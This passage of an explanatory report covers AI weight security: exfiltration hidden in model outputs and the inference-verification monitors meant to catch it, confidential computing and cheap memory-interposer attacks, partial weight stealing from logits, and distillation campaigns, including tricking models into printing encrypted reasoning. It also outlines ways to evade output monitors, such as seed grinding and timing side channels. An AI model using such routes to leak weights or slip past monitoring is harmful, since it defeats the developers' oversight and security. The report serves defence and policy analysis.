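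That jump depends heavily on the assumed compression and chance of detection. A 32-fold reduction leaves half a bit per weight, which is slightly more compression than any in the exam results above. With the better-supported 14-fold reduction, the text-only theft takes about 430 days and succeeds 65 percent of the time. If the chance of detection is 1 percent a day instead of 0.1, even the 32-fold version succeeds only 15 percent of the time. Nobody knows the true chance of detection, which Brown and colleagues call highly situational. They also assume it stays the same however much data the thief sends, and they leave out the computation needed to compress the weights on the victim's own machines, which might be detected.

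The difference between the rows is more robust, and it suggests a cheap defence. A company can keep the machines that hold a language model's weights physically separate from those that produce images, voice and video. The language model's machines then only have to send out text, so the limit on their outgoing data can be much lower.

### Changing or marking the weights

A company can also try to alter the weights so that they are harder to compress. Compression relies on patterns, so Brown and colleagues trained a small model with a penalty on correlations between the rows of its weight matrices, which made the rows look more random. The compressed file grew by 3 to 10 percent. At best, that would lengthen the 62-day theft in the opening example to about 69 days.

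Another idea, proposed by Buck Shlegeris in 2023, is to keep changing the weights while the thief copies them. In the attention layers, which relate words to one another, certain pairs of matrices affect the output only through their product. The server can multiply one by some matrix and the other by that matrix's inverse without changing the model's answers, much as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 both make 24. If the server does this every few minutes, the pieces that a slow thief copied at different times no longer fit together.

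The product itself stays the same, however, so a thief can use it to convert every piece to a standard form. Brown and colleagues did this for one layer and recovered a useful version with only tens of training steps. Recovering all the layers together was much harder, so the defence would still take the thief some work to undo. Adding noise to the weights disrupted the conversion but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6 percent, and they expected a sophisticated attacker to filter the noise out.

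*CloakLM* (2026) describes a related defence that breaks up the weights and shuffles their physical positions in the GPU's memory. It is meant to stop attackers who read the memory from outside, such as another customer on the same hardware or someone tapping the connections between chips. It would probably do less against an intruder who controls the serving software, since that software has to find the weights to use them.

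Brown and colleagues thought watermarking was the most promising of their three defences. They very slightly changed weights scattered across one layer, so that together the changes encoded a 128-bit message giving the time and place of that copy. This took a tenth of a second on one data-centre GPU. After the model was fine-tuned on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 percent of the raw bits were wrong, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. If the company later obtained a stolen copy, it could tell which of its data centres the copy came from and when.

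A watermark cannot stop the theft, and the company needs the stolen weights to read this one, so it cannot check for the mark if the thief keeps the file private. The test was also mild. Brown and colleagues did not deliberately try to remove the mark, and they used only 1.2 million tokens, compared with the billion they used to repair their most successful compressed model. It would be useful to know whether the mark survives their own attack.

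### Checking that the model wrote its own answers

If stolen weights have to leave inside ordinary answers, a company could inspect the answers. In *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (2024), Adam Karvonen suggested a simple filter in which a language model flags improbable outgoing text. This catches a page of random-looking characters but misses data that a careful thief hides by choosing among likely words.

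*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter test, which checks whether the model would have chosen each token (a word or part of a word) in the output. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the serving software picks one using a pseudo-random number generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt, settings and seed can repeat the choice.

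Suppose the text so far is "The train was", and the model gives "late" a probability of 60 percent, "early" 30 percent and "full" 10 percent. The software might pick "late" for any number up to 0.6, "early" for one between 0.6 and 0.9, and "full" above that. If the number is 0.72, the next word must be "early". An intruder who needs "late" there to encode a hidden bit has to override that choice. Recomputing the sentence exposes the change, even though the sentence still reads normally.

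In the proposed system, the gateway logs every request and answer with its seed. A separate verification server takes a random sample and runs each conversation through a trusted copy of the model. It can process all the tokens of an answer in a single pass, so checking an answer takes considerably less computing time than generating it. The server checks each token using the text that was actually sent before it, so one mismatch does not affect the rest of the comparison.

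Machines that have not been tampered with sometimes produce different outputs, however. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). Different chips and programs add in different orders, and the order can change on a single machine depending on how many requests it is handling. If the random number lies almost exactly on the border between "late" and "early", a tiny rounding difference can change the word.

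Rinberg and colleagues measured how often this happens by sending OpenAI's GPT-4o mini the same prompt with the same seed 1,000 times. About 95 percent of the positions in the answers had only one continuation, and most of the others had two. When they ran a small Llama model on their own machines, 99.8 percent of positions had only one.

A thief can still hide data in these borderline cases, because the checker has to accept either token and a free choice between two tokens carries one bit. Rinberg and colleagues therefore score each token by how likely small numerical errors are to have produced it, and treat low scores as suspicious. They also check whether the token was among the model's top few candidates, because the score alone gave about 0.1 percent of honest tokens the worst possible rating.

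They then calculate an upper limit on how much data any thief could send. If the checker would accept n different tokens at some position, the choice among them carries at most log₂ n bits. Adding this up over an answer gives the limit without having to guess the thief's method.

### The measured slowdown and false alarms

Rinberg and colleagues tested four open models, with 3 to 30 billion weights, on 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5 percent of the channel's capacity without detection, so a theft that would otherwise take one day would take more than 200 days.

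The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper gives two figures. The abstract puts it below 10⁻², or 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. The rate applies to individual tokens, so a service that checked a trillion tokens would wrongly flag up to 10 billion at the first rate and 100 million at the second. Either way, a security team could not act on single tokens and would have to look for users or machines with too many flags. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how best to combine the flags.

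The slowdown also depends on the thief being unable to compress the weights. In the example of a 2-terabyte model and 2 terabytes of answers a day, the check cuts the usable outflow to 10 gigabytes a day, so the theft takes 200 days. With 16-fold compression, it takes 12 or 13 days.

That result, however, applies to a thief who receives every answer the service sends. If the thief's accounts receive only 0.2 percent of the output, as in Brown and colleagues' scenario, the same theft, with compression, takes about 17 years. Limiting how many accounts one person can open, and how much each can download, may therefore help as much as a better detector.

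Checking a random sample of messages can be enough to catch a slow theft. If 1 percent of messages carry hidden data, a sample of 460 will include at least one of them 99 percent of the time, although the checker still has to recognise the hidden data. A fast theft is harder to stop, because an intruder who controls 10,000 servers could send a ten-thousandth of the file from each and finish before anyone reviewed the flagged messages. The company could instead hold back each answer until it passes a check, but it would have to check every answer and users would have to wait.

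Another weakness is that the experiment used ordinary prompts. A thief chooses the prompts, and may find some that produce many more borderline choices. Rinberg and colleagues say it is an open question how much this would help. They also did not test speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a service by having a small model draft text for the large one. Some versions accept several possible tokens, which would leave more room for hidden data.

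### Ways around the check

The scheme works only if several parts of the system remain uncompromised. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the intruder controls the serving machine but not the verification server, and cannot alter the logs or predict which answers the server will check. The random numbers must also come from a trusted source. Otherwise the intruder could try one seed after another until the model's normal sampling produced text that encoded the hidden message, and every word would pass the check.

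They also exclude side channels, which carry information by some means other than the text. For instance, an intruder could send each token slightly early or late, and an accomplice could read the timing as ones and zeros. Sending replies at a steady pace and padding them to standard lengths would block some of these channels, but users would get slower answers. Brown and colleagues likewise consider only data hidden in the model's normal output.

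Thieves could also take weights through developers' machines and backup systems. A backup service may hold an encrypted copy of the weights outside the network that the upload limit protects. A thief who takes that copy needs only the decryption key from inside the network, and a 32-byte key would fit within any workable upload limit.

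## Keeping weights encrypted while a model runs

Encryption on disks and cables still leaves the weights readable on the serving machine, and confidential computing is meant to close that gap.

Ideally, the chips would never decrypt the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows this in principle, because it lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. Textbook RSA has this property, but only for multiplication. With the public key (3, 33), a sender encrypts a number by cubing it, dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Someone without the private key can multiply 8 by 31 to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33, and 17 is the encryption of 2 × 4, or 8.

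Fully homomorphic encryption allows both addition and multiplication on encrypted numbers, which is enough to approximate a whole language model. But the encrypted numbers are much larger than the originals, and each operation on them takes many ordinary ones. Each operation also adds to the random noise that hides the data, so the computer must regularly run a slow procedure to reduce the noise. According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint design by the security firm Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, the technique was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere, and confidential computing tries to make that place as small as possible.

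### From encrypted file to encrypted answer

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker may control everything outside the secure enclave, including the rest of the server, the network and the storage. Their design works like this:

1. As in an ordinary system, the model's owner stores the weights encrypted and gives the key to a separate key service.
2. The server starts a small program in an enclave. The hardware closes the enclave's memory to the server's own operating system and to the hypervisor, the software that divides a server among several customers. This shuts out the cloud company's administrators, other customers on the same server and any intruder who has taken over the operating system.
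3. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the program and signs a statement that contains it, usually with an elliptic-curve signature. This is called attestation. An administrator who swaps in a program that copies out the weights will change the fingerprint. The statement also includes a new public key that the enclave has just made.
4. The key service checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are right, it encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's new public key and sends it over. The cloud company carries this message but cannot read it.
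5. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads the model.
6. The user's software checks the attestation too, and encrypts the prompt so that only the enclave can read it. The answer goes back the same way. This keeps the conversation from the cloud company and also from the model owner's staff.

The last step is optional. A company can instead decrypt prompts at its gateway and use the enclave only to protect the weights. If it encrypts prompts all the way to the enclave, it also has to move any filters for dangerous requests into the enclave, because the gateway can't read the prompts.

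### Who could still get at the weights

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that an enclave separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. The model's owner has to trust the chip's maker but not the cloud company's administrators. The maker's hardware must isolate the enclave correctly, and the keys behind its attestations must stay secret.

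Attestation identifies the program in the enclave, but it does not show that the program is free of malicious code or bugs. A flaw in the serving software inside the enclave could expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want the model's owner and the cloud company to share the source code, so that each can check it. They also recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets an identical file. Otherwise, whoever compiles the program could add code that leaks the weights, and checking the shared source code would not reveal it.

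The key service is just as sensitive. The most convenient choice is the cloud company's own key service, which can often check attestations already. However, an intruder who takes over the model owner's administrator account could change the service's access rules to give themselves access and decrypt the stored weights without attacking the enclave. The cloud company could also bypass the rules. A model owner can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine, but building a secure service and checking attestations correctly are both difficult.

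The strictest option is to generate the key inside the enclave and never let it leave. RAND calls for this at SL4 and above. This is awkward because some enclaves have no permanent storage, so an enclave that holds the key may have to run continuously.

Old software is another risk. If a company replaces an enclave program that has a serious bug but forgets to remove the old fingerprint from the key service's list, an intruder can start the old version and exploit the bug to get the weights. The old version will pass attestation because it is genuine. Confidential inference also does not protect readable copies of the weights left on the machines that trained the model.

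### Nvidia's accelerators and Apple's private cloud

Large models run on accelerators such as GPUs, so the protection has to extend beyond the CPU, the server's main processor. In Nvidia's recent designs, the CPU and the GPU each have a protected area. The CPU's protected area decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for transfer to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival. The GPU also produces its own attestation and disables the debugging tools that could reveal its memory.

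*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a current confidential computing system with eight Nvidia Blackwell B200 GPUs. On the CPU side, Intel's TDX technology turns a whole virtual machine into an enclave. The system encrypts the links between the CPU and the GPUs, and among the GPUs.

Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights as encrypted in the GPU's memory. *CloakLM* disagrees, saying that Nvidia's hardware controls who may read that memory but the weights are stored there in readable form, because decrypting them at every use would be too slow. It adds that Nvidia's encryption does not cover the ordinary network links between racks. A model spread over several racks needs separate protection for that traffic.

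Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to run AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It originally ran on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. Apple extended it to Google Cloud in June 2026, the first time it had used other companies' data centres, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. NVIDIA reports that the new servers use Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. Google Cloud says the other layers of protection include Intel TDX, its own Titan security chip and open-source software on the host.

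Apple's system has stricter rules than a basic enclave. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* lists among them "stateless computation", meaning that the servers do not keep a user's data after answering, and "no privileged runtime access", meaning that not even administrators have special access while the system is running. Outsiders can also inspect the software. These rules mainly protect users' privacy. The design from Anthropic and Pattern Labs aims to protect the weights as well, so that a developer could place a model in someone else's data centre without sharing it. It is a reference design rather than a system serving the public, as Apple's is.

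### The cost in speed

Two teams each ran the same models with confidential mode on and off. Wang, Waqas and Smith used one Nvidia GPU from the older Hopper generation on Google Cloud (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026), and Asad and Grunseid used their B200 server.

| Chips | Model and software | Loss of output in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% |
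| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17% |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | About 1%, at worst 6.5% |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | 3–4% |
| Eight B200s | Training two in-house models | 10–13% |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7 and 21.1 percent because they divide the drop in speed by the slower, confidential speed. Those figures show how much extra capacity a company would need to make up for the loss. On the H100, users also waited 22 to 28 percent longer for the first token of an answer.

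Most of the slowdown from confidential mode on a single B200 comes from communication between the CPU and GPU. The CPU sends the GPU a series of commands for each token, and confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In one test, generating the next token for eight users at once took about 185 commands, so the time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Encrypting the data took only about half a percent of the processor's time. Software can avoid most of the delay by recording the commands once and replaying them as a bundle. In a simplified test, this cut the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

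The 34–39 percent loss had another cause. Normally the GPU works on the next token while the CPU collects the last one, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the CPU to finish. Moving the collection to a separate worker program removed almost all of the loss.

When a model runs on several GPUs, encryption reduces the capacity of the links between them by 10 to 18 percent. Better software cannot restore that capacity, but the reduction matters only when the GPUs exchange a lot of data. On the eight-GPU server, the performance loss rose to 14 percent when answers were only 256 tokens long, because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, and that step takes up a larger share of the run when answers are short.

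The B200 results suggest that speed is no longer a strong reason to avoid confidential inference, at least for a company that can adapt its software. But they come from a single server and from employees of Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing. Single runs of one eight-GPU test also varied from about 1 to 5 percent, so small differences in the table mean little. Wang and colleagues did not look for the cause of the H100's slowdown, so it is unclear how much of it better software would remove.

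Neither team tested whether the protection works. Wang and colleagues even ran their machine without enabling Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a computer.

### Reading encrypted memory for under $1,000

An enclave's working data does not fit inside the CPU, so the CPU encrypts it and sends it to memory modules on the motherboard. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the CPU and a memory module. KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham. Teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then TEE.fail.

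| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 (newer) | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD enclave |

Battering RAM interferes with the signals to the memory so that a request for one location reaches a protected one instead. Intel (2025) acknowledges that this lets the attacker read and write an enclave's memory at will.

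WireTap and TEE.fail passively observe encrypted memory traffic. They exploit deterministic memory encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text (Keysight, 2025). An attacker who has seen the encrypted form of a known value can recognise it later without the key. Reading a whole model this way would be slow, but the method works well on a signing program that repeatedly looks up values in a small table, because the sequence of lookups reveals the private key piece by piece. The WireTap researchers extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

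Older Intel enclaves on personal computers had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave up some of that strength to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Earlier work had estimated that a physical attack on enclave memory would cost about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts with tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

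All three attacks require someone to open the server and reach its motherboard. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. A dishonest cloud operator has both kinds of access, and a maintenance technician working with an outside hacker might too.

None of the researchers stole a model's weights, but a stolen attestation key could make that fairly easy. Its holder can sign a false statement that an ordinary machine is a secure enclave. Chuang and colleagues did this with a stolen Intel key, and presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own. They then ran an unprotected chatbot interface that passed Nvidia's attestation checks. A key service that accepted the same false evidence would send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights.

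If the key service accepts any up-to-date Intel chip, a thief could buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use that key to request the weights, without physical access to the victim's servers. A good defence is to accept only a list of specific chips known to be in guarded buildings, so that the thief has to tamper with one of those machines. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects that rely on enclaves have begun to use such lists or to verify where a machine is.

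### The chip makers' reply

Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to stop physical attacks. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the company had already described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and did not change its position after the DDR5 attack. Intel offers an integrity mode on newer processors that helps against attacks that redirect memory requests, such as Battering RAM. But it told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot update the encryption on current CPUs to stop attacks that only observe memory traffic.

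The reply is consistent with the companies' technical documents, but it leaves a large gap in the protection. The enclave keeps out an administrator who has only software access, but not a technician who can open the server and work on its hardware. The physical security of the data centre therefore matters as much to a model's owner as it did before. RAND's conditions for confidential computing at SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attack, which these CPUs do not provide.

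In the draft standard for SL5, Thiergart and colleagues found that Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's enclave to isolate the GPU's memory and to verify the code that runs on the GPU. An attacker who breaks the CPU's enclave could therefore undermine the GPU's protection without attacking the GPU directly.

### Accelerators that protect themselves

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues call for accelerators that can deny the CPU access to their memory, whatever software the CPU is running. The weights would stay encrypted as they passed through the CPU, and only the accelerator could decrypt them, so attacks on CPU memory would no longer expose them. They also call for tamper protection around the accelerator's memory and computing cores, where the data has to be readable.

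Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, takes this approach. The accelerator controls its own memory isolation, and the owner does not have to trust the CPU. Ascend-CC also attests the order in which the accelerator runs its tasks, because an intruder might combine operations that are individually harmless and permitted into a way of copying out data. Thiergart and colleagues call Ascend-CC promising, but it is still far from being a product. They warn that such features take years to develop, so AI companies have to ask for them while chip makers are still designing the hardware.

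Thiergart and colleagues also suggest that a company could prevent such combinations on existing chips by allowing only a few large, fixed programs on the accelerator, after verifying that they cannot leak data, either alone or together. This would not require the chip maker's help, but it would make the company's software harder to build and change.

A secure weight module would go further in protecting the hardware itself. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes it as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that guards weights against theft or misuse. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked AI security projects for the paper, placing confidential computing fourth in importance and the module eighth.

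Banks keep cryptographic keys in tamper-resistant devices, some of which erase the keys if anyone opens the case. Building such a device for model weights is harder because accelerators have to read a large part of the weights for every token, whereas a key is a few dozen bytes long and can be used without leaving the device. The device would have to contain the accelerators or connect to them over a very fast protected link. It would also need cooling and repairs, which are difficult to provide if nobody may open the case.

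### Scrambling the GPU's memory

CloakLM shuffles a model's weights in GPU memory without needing new hardware. Serving software normally stores a model in long, continuous stretches, so someone who copies the memory can work out where each layer starts and ends. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights in 2-megabyte blocks. The serving software keeps a map of their locations, so the model still works normally.

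CloakLM's developers tested it against an attack that copies GPU memory over the link to the CPU, then tries arrangements of the pieces until the model gives a known correct answer. With the normal memory layout, they rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With CloakLM on, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. Those 64 megabytes make up 32 blocks, which can be arranged in 32!, or about 2.6 × 10³⁵, orders.

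That number overstates the protection, because a thief might not have to try whole arrangements. The values in neighbouring blocks may show which blocks belong together. The developers did not test an attack that looks for such patterns, and they acknowledge that determined attackers may eventually get around the scrambling.

Another test of CloakLM involved an attacker who taps the link between CPU and GPU while the model loads. CloakLM reduced the stolen copy's accuracy from about 90 percent to about 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. However, the tap was simulated in software, and the model, which sorts items into two classes, was far simpler than a language model.

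CloakLM also fills the link with meaningless traffic, which increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than 8 minutes. This slows loading the model by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte. Once loaded, models of up to 30 billion weights answered as fast as before, as long as CloakLM reshuffled the memory no more than about once every thousand steps.

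## Copying a model by querying it

A customer with an ordinary account can query a model many times even if its weights are encrypted or scrambled. From the answers, the customer can sometimes calculate a few of the weights, and can much more easily train another model to behave similarly. Neither method requires a break-in, but an intruder must already control a server to hide stolen weights in a model's answers.

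### Calculating weights from a model's scores

A language model's last step is a multiplication. The model has summed up the text so far in a list of numbers, h, and the final layer, a matrix W, turns that list into one score for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W × h

A model with only three tokens and a list h of two numbers might give scores of 2, 3 and 5 for one prompt and 1, 4 and 5 for another. If the third score is always the sum of the first two, an outsider has learned something about W without seeing it. The outsider also knows that h contains two numbers, because every other set of scores is a weighted sum of these two sets.

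Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models. For less than $20 in queries, they recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that h has 1,024 numbers in Ada and 2,048 in Babbage. They also measured how many numbers h has in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering that model's whole final layer would cost under $2,000.

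OpenAI's interface reported probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues combined the two features to make the interface report a probability for every token. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after hearing of the attack. A slower version of the attack did not need the reported probabilities, so preventing customers from using the two features together made the attack more expensive but still possible.

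The attack was a striking demonstration, but it recovered only a small part of the model. With 100,000 tokens and 10,000 numbers in h, the final layer has a billion weights, a thousandth of a trillion-weight model. The recovered layer is also multiplied by an unknown matrix, because many different pairs of W and h give the same scores. The earlier layers involve more than multiplication, and Carlini and colleagues knew of no practical way to extend the attack to them.

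### Training on another model's answers

Distillation copies a model's behavior without using its weights. The copier sends prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to predict the teacher's answers token by token. The penalty for each token is −ln q, where q is the probability the student assigned to the teacher's token. The penalty is 2.3 when q is 10 percent and falls to 0.7 when training raises q to 50 percent.

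The teacher model can also score the student model's answers or write practice problems for it. Both are useful in reinforcement learning, where the student generates many answers and training favours the ones that score well.

Copying a model by querying it takes little data. If each exchange contains 1,000 tokens of output, 16 million exchanges contain 16 billion tokens, or about 32 gigabytes. The public chatbot in the earlier example, which produces a trillion tokens a day, would generate that much in 23 minutes. An upload limit does not prevent this kind of theft because the attacker is taking the answers that the company sells.

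### The campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) is the most detailed company report on such attacks. It attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
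| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access from resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model.

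Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. None of the three companies had publicly responded when TechInformed reported the accusations.

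Google has described a smaller case, an attack on Gemini involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare.

### The American government's warning

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic named. The agencies say the six companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, starting in late 2024 at the latest. They say Moonshot in particular used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

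Parts of the advisory are careless. The models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 include Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These slips are a reason not to rely on the details, but they don't show that the main accusation is wrong.

The agencies also say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that this is an inference and that the advisory offers no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

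China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had not read the reports in question but attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

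### Hidden reasoning and the October flaw

Many recent models write out their reasoning at length before they answer. This reasoning is more useful for training a copy than the answer alone, because it includes the dead ends and corrections. OpenAI therefore shows its API customers only a summary. They receive the full reasoning as an encrypted block, which they can't read but can send back with the next question so that the model can continue from it.

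The weakness is that the company's servers will decrypt the block for a model, which may then repeat its contents. Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, used this to recover hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. They passed blocks from a strong model to a weaker one from the same company, which was easier to prompt to copy them out. They also decoded 315,320 blocks that developers had unknowingly published in their logs, and found 182 passwords or other credentials in them.

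The companies had blocked this route by August, but that month the security firm Xint found another. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) made it public on October 26. OpenAI had stopped one model from opening another's reasoning blocks. It also let users compress a long conversation into a shorter encrypted item, which different models could still open. A user could therefore pass reasoning from one model to another inside a compressed conversation, and the second model would print it. OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 23 and paid Xint $6,000.

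OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 30, describes a campaign that began in early July. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. OpenAI logged 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts, according to Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that the company gave no hard evidence for the link.

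OpenAI has since tied each reasoning block to the messages before it, so the block becomes useless if someone edits the conversation. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra. A million attempts would yield about 2,000 traces instead of 540,000. OpenAI ran this test itself, and Xint's discovery shows that outsiders may find routes that a company's testers missed.

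O’Shei objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them to tell when an AI agent is going wrong. Hiding them is a real drawback, particularly for companies that let agents work for hours without supervision.

### How much the copier gains

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads a research centre at Georgetown University, told senators in April 2026 that there is strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. But distillation cannot copy a whole model, according to her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). It lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, mostly by supplying data. She thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and warns against policies that assume they cannot innovate.

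Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* takes a more negative view of the same disclosures, arguing that China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone and calling for escalating sanctions. But it acknowledges that the gain from a campaign is hard to measure from outside, and probably depends on which ability is copied and how well the copier can use the data.

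The agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is the core of the six companies' development. They infer this largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because the number of queries reflects how much a company wanted the data, not how much the data helped. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than 1 percent of the total that Anthropic counted. A better test would be to train the same student with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results, but only the companies could do this for their own models. Even Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, said the copies do not match the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

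Public experiments give some idea of how much a model's hidden reasoning helps in training a copy. OpenAI trained student models on coding and defensive security tasks, and those trained on exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that this advantage can disappear. Training students on data that customers can easily get from current interfaces, then applying reinforcement learning, improved their reasoning as much as attacks that extract the full hidden traces did.

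The two results may differ because of the tasks or the amount of further training. If Javaheri and colleagues are right, hiding the reasoning mainly increases the computing power a copier needs, so it would matter more to a company short of chips than to one with plenty.

### Where legitimate use ends

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. Toner says people in the field generally accept the academic use as long as the resulting model does not compete with the original model's owner. Using distillation to train a competitor breaks the American companies' terms of service, but breach of contract is a much narrower charge than theft.

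The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, would define illicit copying as copying that involves unauthorised access, including the use of false credentials and getting around geographic limits. This is easier to apply than a rule about how a model's answers may be used. It would cover the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic described, but not the use of openly published models, such as the Chinese ones that American companies have distilled.

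American AI companies are in an awkward position when they complain that others copy their models. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and news organisations are suing them for training on copyrighted work. Just Security responds that scraping the web did not involve tens of thousands of fake accounts, that American courts can hold American companies responsible, and that the government has its own interest in keeping the models' abilities from China's military. These points justify a government response better than the companies' indignation.

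### Account checks, rate limits and worse answers

A cap on each account's use would drive away ordinary customers if it were low enough to stop either of these cases. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts come to about 670 each, which a keen programmer might make in a few weeks. OpenAI's case averaged four extraction requests per account.

Companies therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details, synchronised timing or thousands of variations on one prompt. They also check identities more strictly. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the account types fraudsters had used most. A campaign can spread over several companies and cloud services, so the agencies want them to share what they find.

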